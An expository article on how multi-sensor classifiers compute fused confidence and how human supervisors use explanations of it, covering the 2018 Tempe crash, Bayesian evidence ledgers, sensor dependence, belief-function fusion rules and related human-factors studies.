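# Explaining confidence in multi-sensor classifier outputs and how human supervisors use such explanations

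## Fused confidence scores and the people who act on them

A multi-sensor classifier is a program that uses measurements from several instruments, such as a radar, a sonar and a camera, to assign what they detect to one class from a fixed list, such as pedestrian or vehicle, or mine or rock. Many such programs also compute a probability for each class. Often a human supervisor sees the classification and decides whether to act on it. Engineers work on how to compute, check and explain the probabilities. Psychologists run experiments on how supervisors use them, which is not always how the engineers intended.

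### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted the car from a Volvo, and a safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software relied mainly on one lidar (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

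| Seconds before impact | Label, and the sensor behind it | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times (lidar) | Alternating between the two paths above |
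| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Fully in the car's way |

The changes of label did damage of their own. The software predicted an object's path from two things, the usual goal of objects with that label and the object's earlier positions, and it threw the earlier positions away whenever the label changed. So a woman who was walking across the road became, several times over, a new object that had only just appeared. Uber later changed the software to keep the positions. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. (Uber had by then also taught the software that people sometimes cross away from crosswalks, so the simulation can't show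 how much the lost positions mattered by themselves.)

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then delay braking for one second, because the company worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms and wanted to give the operator time to take over. The operator received no signal that this second had begun. The first warning sound came 0.2 seconds before impact.

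Until then, she had a tablet that displayed the route and the car's movement and let her tag unusual events with a touch or two. Nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that it showed her the changing labels or any measure of doubt about them.

A changing label on a tablet would not have helped the operator, because she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. An alarm at the first change of label might have helped, but a car that sounded one at every change would presumably do so all day, and operators would learn to ignore it.

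The NTSB also considered factors beyond the individual driver. Until the autumn of 2017, a second crew member had sat beside the driver with a laptop, watching the car's path and noting odd behaviour. Uber then merged the two jobs into one. The NTSB also cited long-standing research on complacency, which shows that people are worse at catching the failures of a machine that seldom fails. Better classifiers therefore don't remove the supervisor's problem of catching failures, and may make it harder.

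### Where fusion happens

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as reflected laser light or an echo, into data. Fusion combines data or judgements from several sensors into one classification. Engineers can place fusion at different points between the sensors and the final classification, and their choice limits what anyone can explain afterwards.

Engineers can combine the raw sensor data before classifying it. For example, software might project each lidar point onto the camera image, so that a pixel has a distance as well as a colour, and a single classifier then works on the combined image. This keeps faint patterns that show up only when both instruments cover the same spot. However, the instruments must be closely aligned in space and time, and supervisors have no separate lidar or camera classification to inspect.

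A system can instead fuse learned features, the intermediate values a neural network computes before its final output. One network turns a sonar image into a list of a few hundred numbers, a second does the same with a photograph, and a final stage computes the class probabilities from both lists. Few of the numbers in these lists correspond to anything a person could name, so tracing the result back to one sensor takes extra work.

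Each sensor can also have its own classifier, with only the classifiers' decisions fused. A radar classifier might give "vehicle" 60% while a camera classifier gives it 30%, and a rule such as averaging or voting combines the two figures into one. The supervisor can at least see what each sensor favoured, but each classifier has already discarded whatever it could not use alone, including evidence that would have been useful in combination with the other sensor's data.

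The Tempe software seems closest to fusion of separate decisions. The NTSB's timeline attributes each label to the radar or the lidar, and the NTSB describes a priority scheme that favoured certain sensors and more recent observations. But this description is brief, and the software may have combined the sensors' data earlier in ways that the timeline doesn't show.

### What a supervisor may ask

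A simple invented example, with invented numbers, makes the mathematics easier to follow. An object on the seabed is either a mine or something harmless, such as an old anchor or an oil drum, and 5% of such objects are mines. A sonar forms an image of the object from echoes, a magnetometer measures how much it disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and a camera photographs it from close by. A classifier combines the three readings into a single probability that the object is a mine, called the fused probability, and a supervisor has to decide whether to treat the object as one.

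A supervisor may want to know how high the system's confidence is, which inputs produced it, or why it isn't higher. An explanation that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

A supervisor who asks how sure the system is needs a confidence level, given as a number, a word or a graphic. She also needs a reason to believe it, since a system can display "80%" whether or not that figure is accurate. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, provides that reason. If the system is well calibrated, about 80% of the past objects to which it gave an 80% chance of being mines turned out to be mines. Because this evidence comes from other objects, it helps her judge how far to trust the system's percentages in general but gives her no information about the object in front of her.

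Suppose two objects get the same fused probability of being a mine. Nearly all the support for "mine" came from the sonar for the first object, and from the magnetometer and the camera for the second. If the sonar has been unreliable since morning, the supervisor should discount the first object's probability and keep the second's. She couldn't learn this from a confidence level, however well calibrated over past cases. She needs an attribution, which divides the output among the inputs.

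Attribution to sensors also doesn't show why the classifier is unsure, which the supervisor needs to know because the remedy depends on the source of the doubt. Two more objects might have the same probability and the same division among sensors. One photograph is blurred because silt had clouded the water. The other is sharp, but the shape in it resembles nothing in the classifier's training examples. A second pass in clearer water may settle the blurred case, but a second sharp photograph of the strange object would not help, and the supervisor would do better to ask someone who knows old munitions. In a third case, the magnetometer's reading points to a mine and the camera's to a harmless object, and she might resolve the conflict by checking whichever instrument is easier to check.

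In the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB attributed the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That explains why the software did not assign higher confidence to the correct label, but neither a percentage nor a list of sensor contributions would have shown this reason.

### Measuring the use of advice

Experiments can test whether any of these explanations helps. They usually give each participant a series of cases with a classifier's advice on each, some of it wrong, and record whether the participant follows the advice. Following correct advice is scored as correct acceptance, and rejecting wrong advice is scored as correct rejection.

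Here are invented counts for three supervisors who each see 100 classifications, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong.

| Supervisor | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Sensitivity d′ | Response bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 10 | 82 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| B | 40 | 18 | 58 | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| C | 64 | 4 | 68 | 0 | −0.84 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory. Write H for the share of right advice that a person accepts and F for the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. For supervisor A, H is 72/80 = 0.9 and F is 10/20 = 0.5. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Then

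d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Response bias, c, measures how much the person tends to agree or disagree regardless of whether the advice is right, and with this scoring a negative value means a tendency to agree. The theory assumes that a person's impressions of how good the advice is are normally distributed, with the same spread for right advice as for wrong.

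Supervisors A and B are equally good at telling correct classifications from incorrect ones, but A leans towards accepting them and B towards rejecting them. Because most of the classifications are correct, this difference alone means B makes 24 fewer correct decisions than A. Supervisor C accepts 80% of classifications regardless of whether they are correct, which shows no ability to tell them apart, yet C still makes more correct decisions than B. Accepting all 100 classifications unread would give 80 correct decisions, two fewer than A. The percentage of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of discernment when most classifications are correct. An explanation that shifts only c changes how readily people accept classifications, but not how well they can tell which are correct. Such a shift can still be useful if one kind of error is much more harmful than the other.

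If a participant accepts all the right advice or none of the wrong, z becomes infinite, so experimenters commonly adjust the counts, for instance by adding half a case. Some studies compute d′ for telling mines from harmless objects rather than right advice from wrong, and the two values can't be compared. Supervisor A may have reached some of those 72 answers unaided, so agreement with the advice doesn't by itself show that the advice influenced A. For this reason, some experimenters ask for a person's own answer before they reveal the advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice when the person could have known that it was wrong, so A's ten acceptances of wrong advice count as overreliance only where A could have detected the error.

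### Trust and reliance

Every count in that table records an act, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, uses the standard definition from automation research, which describes trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of depending on the system.

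People can rely on automation without trusting it much. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, review laboratory work with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants relied on rather unreliable automation because faults had made the plant too hard to run by hand. In Tempe, the car's inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. This shows that she relied on the car but doesn't establish what she thought of it.

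Balfe and colleagues studied trust in automation and behaviour among experienced British railway signallers at work. They observed the signallers for 90 minutes at a time, sorted their activity into categories such as monitoring, intervening and "quiet time", and compared this with answers to a questionnaire on trust. The signallers worked alongside software that sets routes for trains but does not show in advance which route it will set, so they had to judge from experience when to step in. Groups that intervened more or less often differed on some dimensions of trust. The strongest dimension was understanding of the automation, whereas in laboratory studies it had mostly been reliability and competence. This is encouraging for explaining classifiers to their supervisors, but signalling software already has to be highly reliable, so reliability may explain less of the difference between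 people. The study also shows only an association, because it did not give some signallers an explanation and withhold it from others.

Questionnaires alone carry less weight. Rehman surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choosing. Those who reported more trust also reported more strongly that their trust fitted the system's performance, and those who reported this said that they relied on the system more. The survey did not check the performance of any system, as Rehman acknowledges, so a person like supervisor C could score high on every item. (Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. This is a property of the person's attitude, and a different thing from the calibration of the classifier's probabilities.)

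*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that human overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the revised *Article 113* applies the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. These duties do not cover a navy's mine classifier, because Article 2 excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

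## How sensor evidence adds up to one probability

A sonar image, a magnetometer reading and a photograph have no unit in common, so to combine them a classifier can convert each into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the object is a mine than if it is harmless. The classifier then uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to combine the ratios into the fused probability.

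### From readings to a probability

Suppose engineers tested the sonar on 1,000 mines and 1,000 harmless objects, and got an image like the current one from 600 of the mines and 50 of the harmless objects. The sonar's likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.05 = 12. The magnetometer gave a reading like the current one for 800 of the mines and 100 of the harmless objects, so its ratio is 8. The photograph shows a shape that is twice as common among harmless objects as among mines, so its ratio is 0.5, which counts against the object being a mine.

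The prior probability, before any reading, is 5%. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't, and 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Write M for a mine, N for a harmless object and r for the three readings together. The theorem gives P(M | r) = P(M) × P(r | M) / P(r), where the upright bar means "given", and it gives the same expression for N. Dividing the first by the second removes P(r), so nobody needs to know how common this set of readings is overall:

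P(M | r) / P(N | r) = [P(M) / P(N)] × [P(r | M) / P(r | N)]

The last fraction concerns all three readings at once. It splits into one likelihood ratio per sensor if the readings are independent given the class. This means that a mine which gives this sonar image is no more likely than any other mine to give this magnetometer reading or this photograph, and that the same holds among harmless objects. Then

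posterior odds = prior odds × sonar ratio × magnetometer ratio × camera ratio

= 1/19 × 12 × 8 × 0.5 = 48/19

and odds of 48 to 19 are a probability of 48/67, or 0.72.

Averaging the three sensors' separate probabilities gives a very different answer. With the 5% prior, the probability of a mine is 39% from the sonar alone, 30% from the magnetometer alone and 3% from the camera alone, for an average of 24%. Each of those figures already includes the low prior, and an average can never exceed the highest of them, however many sensors agree.

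The answer also depends heavily on the prior. The same three readings give a 33% probability of a mine in waters where 1% of such objects are mines, and 92% where 20% are. Someone has to decide which waters to base the prior on, and there may be no single right choice. The statistician I. J. Good describes the same difficulty in court in *Weight of Evidence* (1985). The initial probability that an accused person is guilty is much smaller if they are treated as a random inhabitant of the world than as a random resident of the village where the crime took place.

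### The ledger

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is easier to show to a supervisor. Statisticians call the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. Ten times the base-10 logarithm gives the weight in decibans.

| Entry | Odds or likelihood ratio | Decibans | Probability of a mine so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 19 | −12.8 | 5% |
| Sonar | 12 | +10.8 | 39% |
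| Magnetometer | 8 | +9.0 | 83% |
| Camera | 0.5 | −3.0 | 72% |
| Total | 48 to 19 | +4.0 | 72% |

The deciban comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing named the "ban" after Banbury, where printers made the stationery for one of his methods, and called a tenth of it a deciban by analogy with the decibel. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces likelihood ratios back to Johann Lambert in 1760, and the phrase "weight of evidence" in this sense to the philosopher C. S. Peirce in 1878. Good, who worked with Turing, proposed scoring in whole half-decibans to save writing and eyestrain. He thought a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. If he was right, the decimals in the table only help with checking the arithmetic, and a supervisor would lose nothing by seeing −13, +11, +9 and −3.

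For a classifier that computes its probability this way, the ledger is an exact explanation because its entries are the numbers the classifier used, and they add up to the output. Researchers call this match between an explanation and what the model computed faithfulness.

The right-hand column shows why the contributions are in decibans rather than percentage points. The sonar's evidence is stronger, but the sonar raises the probability by 34 points and the magnetometer by 45. If the magnetometer came first, it would add 25 points and the sonar 54. The decibans are the same in either order. Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among its inputs, deal with the effect of order on percentage points by averaging over all the orders. Good objected to percentage points for a related reason. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are equal in points, but the second ends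 in certainty.

People don't seem to think in decibans, though. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) reports an experiment by Elsaesser and Henrion on the words people choose to describe a change in probability. The choice of words followed the difference between the two probabilities more closely than the ratio of the odds. A supervisor will therefore probably want the total as a percentage too, even if the entries stay in decibans.

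Even a reliable sensor's entries vary a lot from object to object. Good gives a result of Turing's for normally distributed weights of evidence. If a sensor's readings favour the truth by 16 decibans on average, a factor of 40, the standard deviation is about 12 decibans. About one reading in six is then worth less than 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5, and about one in 740 favours the wrong answer by a factor of more than 100. Good called this disturbing for radar. A single weak or contrary entry is therefore poor evidence that a sensor is broken.

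The total can hide how much evidence there is. Entries of +20 and −20 decibans cancel out, leaving the probability at the prior, as if there were no readings. In the discussion printed with Good's survey, the philosopher T. Seidenfeld recalled that the economist J. M. Keynes had used "weight" to mean the combined amount of favourable and unfavourable evidence, not the balance between them. Seidenfeld suggested that weight in this sense might help a person judge when there is enough evidence to stop gathering more and decide. A supervisor can partly judge this weight from the separate entries, but not from the 72%.

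### When two sensors make the same mistake

The ledger assumes independence, but scrap metal can violate this because it can set off both the sonar and the magnetometer. Suppose the 1,000 harmless objects in the engineers' tests were 800 rocks and 200 pieces of scrap, such as anchors and drums.

| Objects | Number tested | Sonar image like this one | Magnetometer reading like this one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
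| Mines | 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 480 |
| Scrap metal | 200 | 32 | 100 | 16 |
| Rocks | 800 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All harmless | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 16 |

The two sensors' individual likelihood ratios are still 12 and 8. If their readings were independent among harmless objects, only 5 of the 1,000 would give both (5% of 10%), but 16 do. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore 0.48/0.016 = 30, not 12 × 8 = 96. Including the camera's likelihood ratio of 0.5 gives posterior odds of 15 to 19. The probability of a mine is then 0.44, so the object is now more likely to be harmless.

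Nothing in the first ledger gives the error away. Each sensor's entry is correct by itself, the sum is right, and the ledger is still perfectly faithful to the classifier. The classifier's calculation is what's wrong, and faithfulness can't reveal that. (A supervisor can make the same kind of mistake if she studies the sonar image herself and adds her impression to a total that already includes it.)

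The dependence comes from the engineers' decision to put scrap and rocks into one class called "harmless", not from the sensors. Half of the scrap excites the magnetometer, whether or not it also excites the sonar, so the readings are independent among scrap. They are also trivially independent among rocks. Good warned more generally that independence usually requires both hypotheses to be "simple" in the statistical sense, which roughly means that neither is a mixture of different cases.

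Splitting the harmless class into rocks and scrap corrects the total. No rock in the tests gave this magnetometer reading, so the object is probably either a mine or scrap. Mines make up 5% of objects and scrap makes up 19% (a fifth of the 95% that are harmless), so the prior odds are 5 to 19, or −5.8 decibans. The sonar adds +5.7, the magnetometer +2.0 and the camera −3.0, for a total of about −1, which is again a probability of 0.44. The magnetometer reading added 9 decibans when the alternative was any harmless object, but it adds only 2 when the alternative is scrap, because scrap is also metal. Engineers can make this correction only if they have thought of scrap and tested the sensors on it.

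Dependence between readings can also make a ledger understate the evidence. If the harmless objects that produce false sonar readings were nearly all rocks, and only 2 of the 1,000 gave both readings, the joint ratio would be 240.

Engineers who know that two sensors overlap, but don't know why, can try a range of assumptions. Roheda, Krim and Riggan (2019), in *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion*, describe two extreme models. One treats the sensors as similar, like five radars pointed at one object, so that an extra sensor only confirms what the others found. The other treats them as dissimilar, so that each sensor brings new information. Most real sensors fall somewhere in between, and one technique that they describe mixes the two extremes with a parameter ρ:

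joint probability = ρ × (value under strongest dependence) + (1 − ρ) × (value under independence)

Of the harmless objects in the table, 16 produced both readings. There would be 5 if the readings were independent and 50 under the strongest dependence, so a ρ of about 0.24 matches the actual count. With the counts for mines unchanged, the fused probability is 72% when ρ is 0 and 20% when ρ is 1. A supervisor who saw that range would at least know how much the probability depends on the assumed ρ.

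### Explaining Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a more general way to handle dependence. It is a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it, and the probability of any complete set of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. On the seabed, an arrow would run from the kind of object (mine, scrap or rock) to each sensor's reading, and the state of the sea might have arrows to both the sonar and the camera. We no longer have to assume that all the sensors are independent given the class, but a reading may now affect the probability of a mine along several paths, so the explanation is more complicated than a list.

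Lacave and Díez distinguish three kinds of explanation for such a network. The first gives the most probable set of causes for the readings, such as "drum, in rough water". The second describes the network itself, which helps experts find errors in it. The third explains the reasoning from these readings to this conclusion, including why the system did not reach a conclusion the user expected. This third kind is closest to the ledger. It can also reveal when a network reaches a right answer through wrong reasoning, which a check of its answers would miss. Lacave and Díez found only isolated work on the subject, and little of it in real use.

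Some of the early work came from medicine. GLADYS, a system for diagnosing stomach complaints that Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones described in 1984, displayed a table of the findings for and against its conclusion. Almond, Madigan and Mosurski worked on explanations in pictures in *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (1997); "belief network" is another name for a Bayesian network. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues developed new explanation methods for clinicians in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (2020).

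In the early 1990s, Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, tested whether such explanations help people. Their program, INSITE, identifies the findings that support a conclusion and those that conflict with it, and traces the paths through which they affect it. They attached it to ALARM, in effect a multi-sensor classifier supervised by the anaesthetist. ALARM is a research network of 37 variables that uses data from the patient's monitors to estimate the probabilities of emergencies during surgery.

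Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each worked through ten written cases. They gave their own diagnosis first, then consulted ALARM and diagnosed again. Each participant had INSITE's explanations for half of the cases. Participants added at least one new wrong diagnosis in 7 of 65 case readings without explanations and in 1 of 65 with them. An anaesthesiologist compared the actions participants planned before and after consulting ALARM, and judged that they had become more confident in 31 readings with explanations and in 19 without.

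These results are less encouraging than they look, because Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM's most probable diagnosis was correct. They point out that the extra confidence would have been harmful if ALARM had been wrong. The study therefore cannot show whether explanations help people reject a wrong diagnosis. Its statistical tests also treat the 130 readings as independent, although they come from 13 people. Explanations might encourage criticism, since participants rated ALARM's model as too simple in 24 readings with explanations and in 14 without, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

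### Weight of evidence for learned classifiers

Most modern classifiers learn from examples and contain no tables of likelihoods. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues adapted weight of evidence to these classifiers in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), building on their earlier *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019). Drawing on philosophy and psychology, they argue that people explain by contrast ("more like flu than a cold") and in small steps, and that a list of weights suits both habits. The list also shows the prior separately from the evidence, whereas many other explanation methods never show the prior.

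Their general formula doesn't assume independence. It computes the weight of each input given the inputs already on the list, so the magnetometer's entry becomes

log [P(magnetometer reading | sonar reading, M) / P(magnetometer reading | sonar reading, N)]

In the scrap example, 80% of the mines with this sonar image also give the magnetometer reading, as do 32% (16 of 50) of the harmless objects with this image. The ratio is 2.5, or 4.0 decibans instead of 9.0. But the entries now depend on which sensor comes first.

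| Entry, in decibans | Sonar first | Magnetometer first |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −12.8 | −12.8 |
| Sonar | +10.8 | +5.7 |
| Magnetometer | +4.0 | +9.0 |
| Camera | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total, before rounding the entries | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both columns are exact, so the magnetometer's contribution no longer has a single correct value. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ordering the inputs by any known structure among them, and otherwise at random or by the size of their weights. A supervisor who saw only the first column could easily conclude that the magnetometer had hardly mattered.

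When there are many classes, the method rules them out in groups. A doctor might first see why an illness looks viral rather than bacterial, and then why it looks like flu rather than another virus. For an object on the seabed, the method could first rule out rocks and then compare a mine with scrap, which is the comparison that corrected the ledger earlier.

The likelihoods are hard to obtain, because a typical learned classifier computes the probability of a class given the readings, not of the readings given a class. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the classifier's predictions and take the likelihoods from that. Where a full model isn't feasible, they assume independence, which brings back the scrap problem. The size of this problem can't be judged from their accuracy test, because both the classifier and the second model in it assumed independence, and they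 say they did not measure the resulting error. They also acknowledge that the method is of limited use for images, where likelihoods are hard to estimate, and two of the three instruments in the seabed example produce images.

Ten people who work with machine learning tried the method in sessions that took 1.7 hours on average. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used the ledgers to answer questions about a classifier that sorts news articles into six categories. Most answered well, and seven gave accurate answers to the questions that required ruling out classes in steps. But seven participants struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring them or using them wrongly. Two gave wrong answers in the main task because they mistook a negative weight for a negative input value.

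The trouble with priors matters a great deal in mine hunting, where the prior is the largest entry in the original ledger. A supervisor who overlooked it would read the sensors' combined ratio of 48 as odds of 48 to 1 and put the probability of a mine at 98% instead of 72%. Participants in the study did correctly answer some questions where the priors were relevant, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up the information from the displayed class probabilities. Showing the prior on the same chart as the evidence may therefore protect people from this mistake even if they can't explain what a prior is. The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so this is only a possibility.

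### Sensors that perform below specification

A likelihood ratio describes how a sensor performs in the conditions in which engineers tested it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the sonar has developed a fault, and that a faulty sonar gives an image like the present one for 30% of objects, mines and harmless objects alike. The probability of the image is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 for a mine and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10 for a harmless object. The likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 5.4, and the fused probability in the original ledger falls from 72% to 53%. A modest doubt about a sensor can thus more than halve its likelihood ratio, because a fault makes the image much more common among harmless objects.

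Roheda and colleagues describe a system that detects such faults automatically. Neural networks use each sensor's data to estimate a set of hidden features that the sensors have in common, and a sensor whose estimate differs from the others' is probably damaged. The system then rebuilds the damaged sensor's features from the shared ones. This may keep the classifier working, but features rebuilt from the other sensors' data contain no new evidence about the object. A ledger that listed them as a separate entry would count the other sensors' evidence twice.

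Naval researchers have had to take sensor quality seriously because ships meet conditions that nobody tested. In a proposition attached to *Sensing what matters*, his doctoral thesis for the Dutch navy, van Norden (2010) wrote that "unforeseen circumstances are normal". The navy had once assigned a specialist to each sensor but now expected one operator to control them all. It also had no set of examples covering every type of object, so van Norden built classifiers from models of the possible objects instead of training them on data.

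These classifiers accept measurements with a stated uncertainty. They can identify which uncertain measurement is limiting the classification, so that the ship can point a sensor at the object with settings suited to the sensor's performance in the current environment. Since there are too many objects to measure at once, the system gives priority to the one that would be most dangerous if the worst remaining possibility were true. In van Norden's simulations, the system classified objects better than existing systems did. He fused the classifiers' results using Dezert–Smarandache theory, a relative of Dempster's rule for combining evidence, instead of multiplying likelihood ratios, because the theory can handle sources that strongly disagree and classes that overlap.

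## How fusion rules handle sensors that disagree

A fused probability of 5% can mean that the sensors found nothing useful, or that strong evidence for a mine and equally strong evidence against it have cancelled out. If the sensors found nothing useful, the supervisor needs more readings. But if they conflict, an instrument may be faulty or the object may be unlike anything the engineers tested, and repeating the same two readings may only produce the same conflict.

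Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory of belief functions in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory can represent this difference because it lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Van Norden's ship classifiers used a related method.

### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

A belief function divides a total of 1 among sets of classes, whereas a probability distribution divides it among single classes. Each set's share is called its "mass". A magnetometer that detects metal can't distinguish a mine from scrap, so its belief function might put a mass of 0.7 on the set {mine, scrap} without dividing it further. The other 0.3 goes to the set of all classes, {mine, scrap, rock}, and is called uncommitted because it favours no class over another. Suppose the object looks a little like a rock in the camera's photograph, so the camera's belief function puts 0.4 on {rock} and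 leaves 0.6 uncommitted.

Dempster's rule takes each pair of class sets, one from each source, multiplies their masses, and assigns the product to the classes the two sets share.

| | Camera: rock (0.4) | Camera: uncommitted (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetometer: mine or scrap (0.7) | 0.28, no shared class | 0.42, mine or scrap |
| Magnetometer: uncommitted (0.3) | 0.12, rock | 0.18, uncommitted |

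The 0.28 is the conflict, C, which is the total mass on combinations that can't both be true. The rule discards it and divides the remaining masses by 1 − C, here 0.72, so that they add up to 1 again. For any set of classes A,

fused mass of A = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs X, Y that overlap in exactly A] / (1 − C)

The result is 0.58 for "mine or scrap", 0.17 for rock and 0.25 uncommitted. No mass supports a mine specifically, but 0.83 (0.58 + 0.25) is compatible with one, so the support for "mine" lies between 0 and 0.83. The range should be wide, since neither sensor can distinguish a mine from scrap.

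### Zadeh's counterexample

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, showed that Dempster's rule can assign complete certainty to a class that both sensors rated very unlikely. In a seabed version of his example, suppose the sonar puts 0.99 on mine and 0.01 on scrap, while the camera puts 0.99 on rock and 0.01 on scrap. The only class they share is scrap, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Everything else is conflict, so C = 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − C gives 1, so the fused result is scrap with certainty.

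One reply is that the rule is right and the inputs are wrong. The sonar gave rock a mass of zero and left no mass uncommitted, which makes a rock impossible. The camera did the same for a mine. If both are correct, only scrap remains, and Bayes' theorem with equal priors gives the same answer. But no real sonar can exclude a rock with certainty. If 0.01 of each sensor's mass is moved from its top class to the class it had excluded, mine and rock get 49.7% each and scrap gets 0.5%.

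This reply seems logically correct, but it requires engineers to get very small numbers right. That is hard with neural networks, which are prone to confident mistakes, as Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*.

Shafer's own remedy for unreliable sources was to discount them before fusion. If η is a source's reliability, from 0 to 1, then each committed mass b and the uncommitted mass u become

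b′ = ηb and u′ = 1 − η + ηu

Yager's rule instead adds the conflict C to the uncommitted mass and skips the division by 1 − C. The table below shows the results of applying several rules to Zadeh's example. The last row is a 2025 method that is discussed again later.

| Rule | Mine | Rock | Scrap | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |
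| Dempster after discounting both sensors by 20% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Discounted belief fusion | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

Yager's rule can give different results depending on the order in which three sensors are combined, even though it seems to represent disagreement more faithfully than the other rules. Suppose two sensors assign 0.8 to "mine", the third assigns 0.8 to "harmless", and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. If engineers apply the rule to one pair and then add the remaining sensor, the fused mass for "mine" is 0.70 when the disagreeing sensor is in the first pair and 0.19 when it comes last. They can avoid this by setting all the conflict aside until every sensor is in, which gives 0.19 in any order, but the one disagreeing sensor then greatly reduces the support that the other two give to "mine".

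### Horizon

*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013, the online edition of a 1997 paper) describes an early practical trial of discounting in Horizon, a prototype decision aid for an Australian submarine's sonar team. A sonar supervisor has to classify a vessel from engine tones, active sonar emissions, periscope sightings, radar and intelligence reports. Some of this evidence concerns the vessel's class, and some concerns only a detail such as its number of diesel engines. Mansell chose belief functions because they handle such mixed levels of detail naturally, not because he thought probability theory couldn't do the job.

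Horizon held 16 lists of attributes, such as country, speed and number of propeller shafts, with links between them taken from reference books. The Oberon class, for instance, was linked to Australia and Canada, two diesels and one shaft, so a report of two diesels counted as evidence about the vessel's class.

Each report also carried a grade for its source: "certain", "probable" (the default) or "possible". Horizon could automatically discount reports with these grades by 0%, 20% and 40% respectively before fusing them. Mansell introduced this partly to answer Zadeh, so that a vessel which one source had wrongly overlooked could still gain support from the others. But discounting could leave the result inconclusive, and he suggested training operators to repeat the fusion without it when that happened. This seems a bad habit to teach, because it removes the protection against unreliable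 sources when the evidence is weakest.

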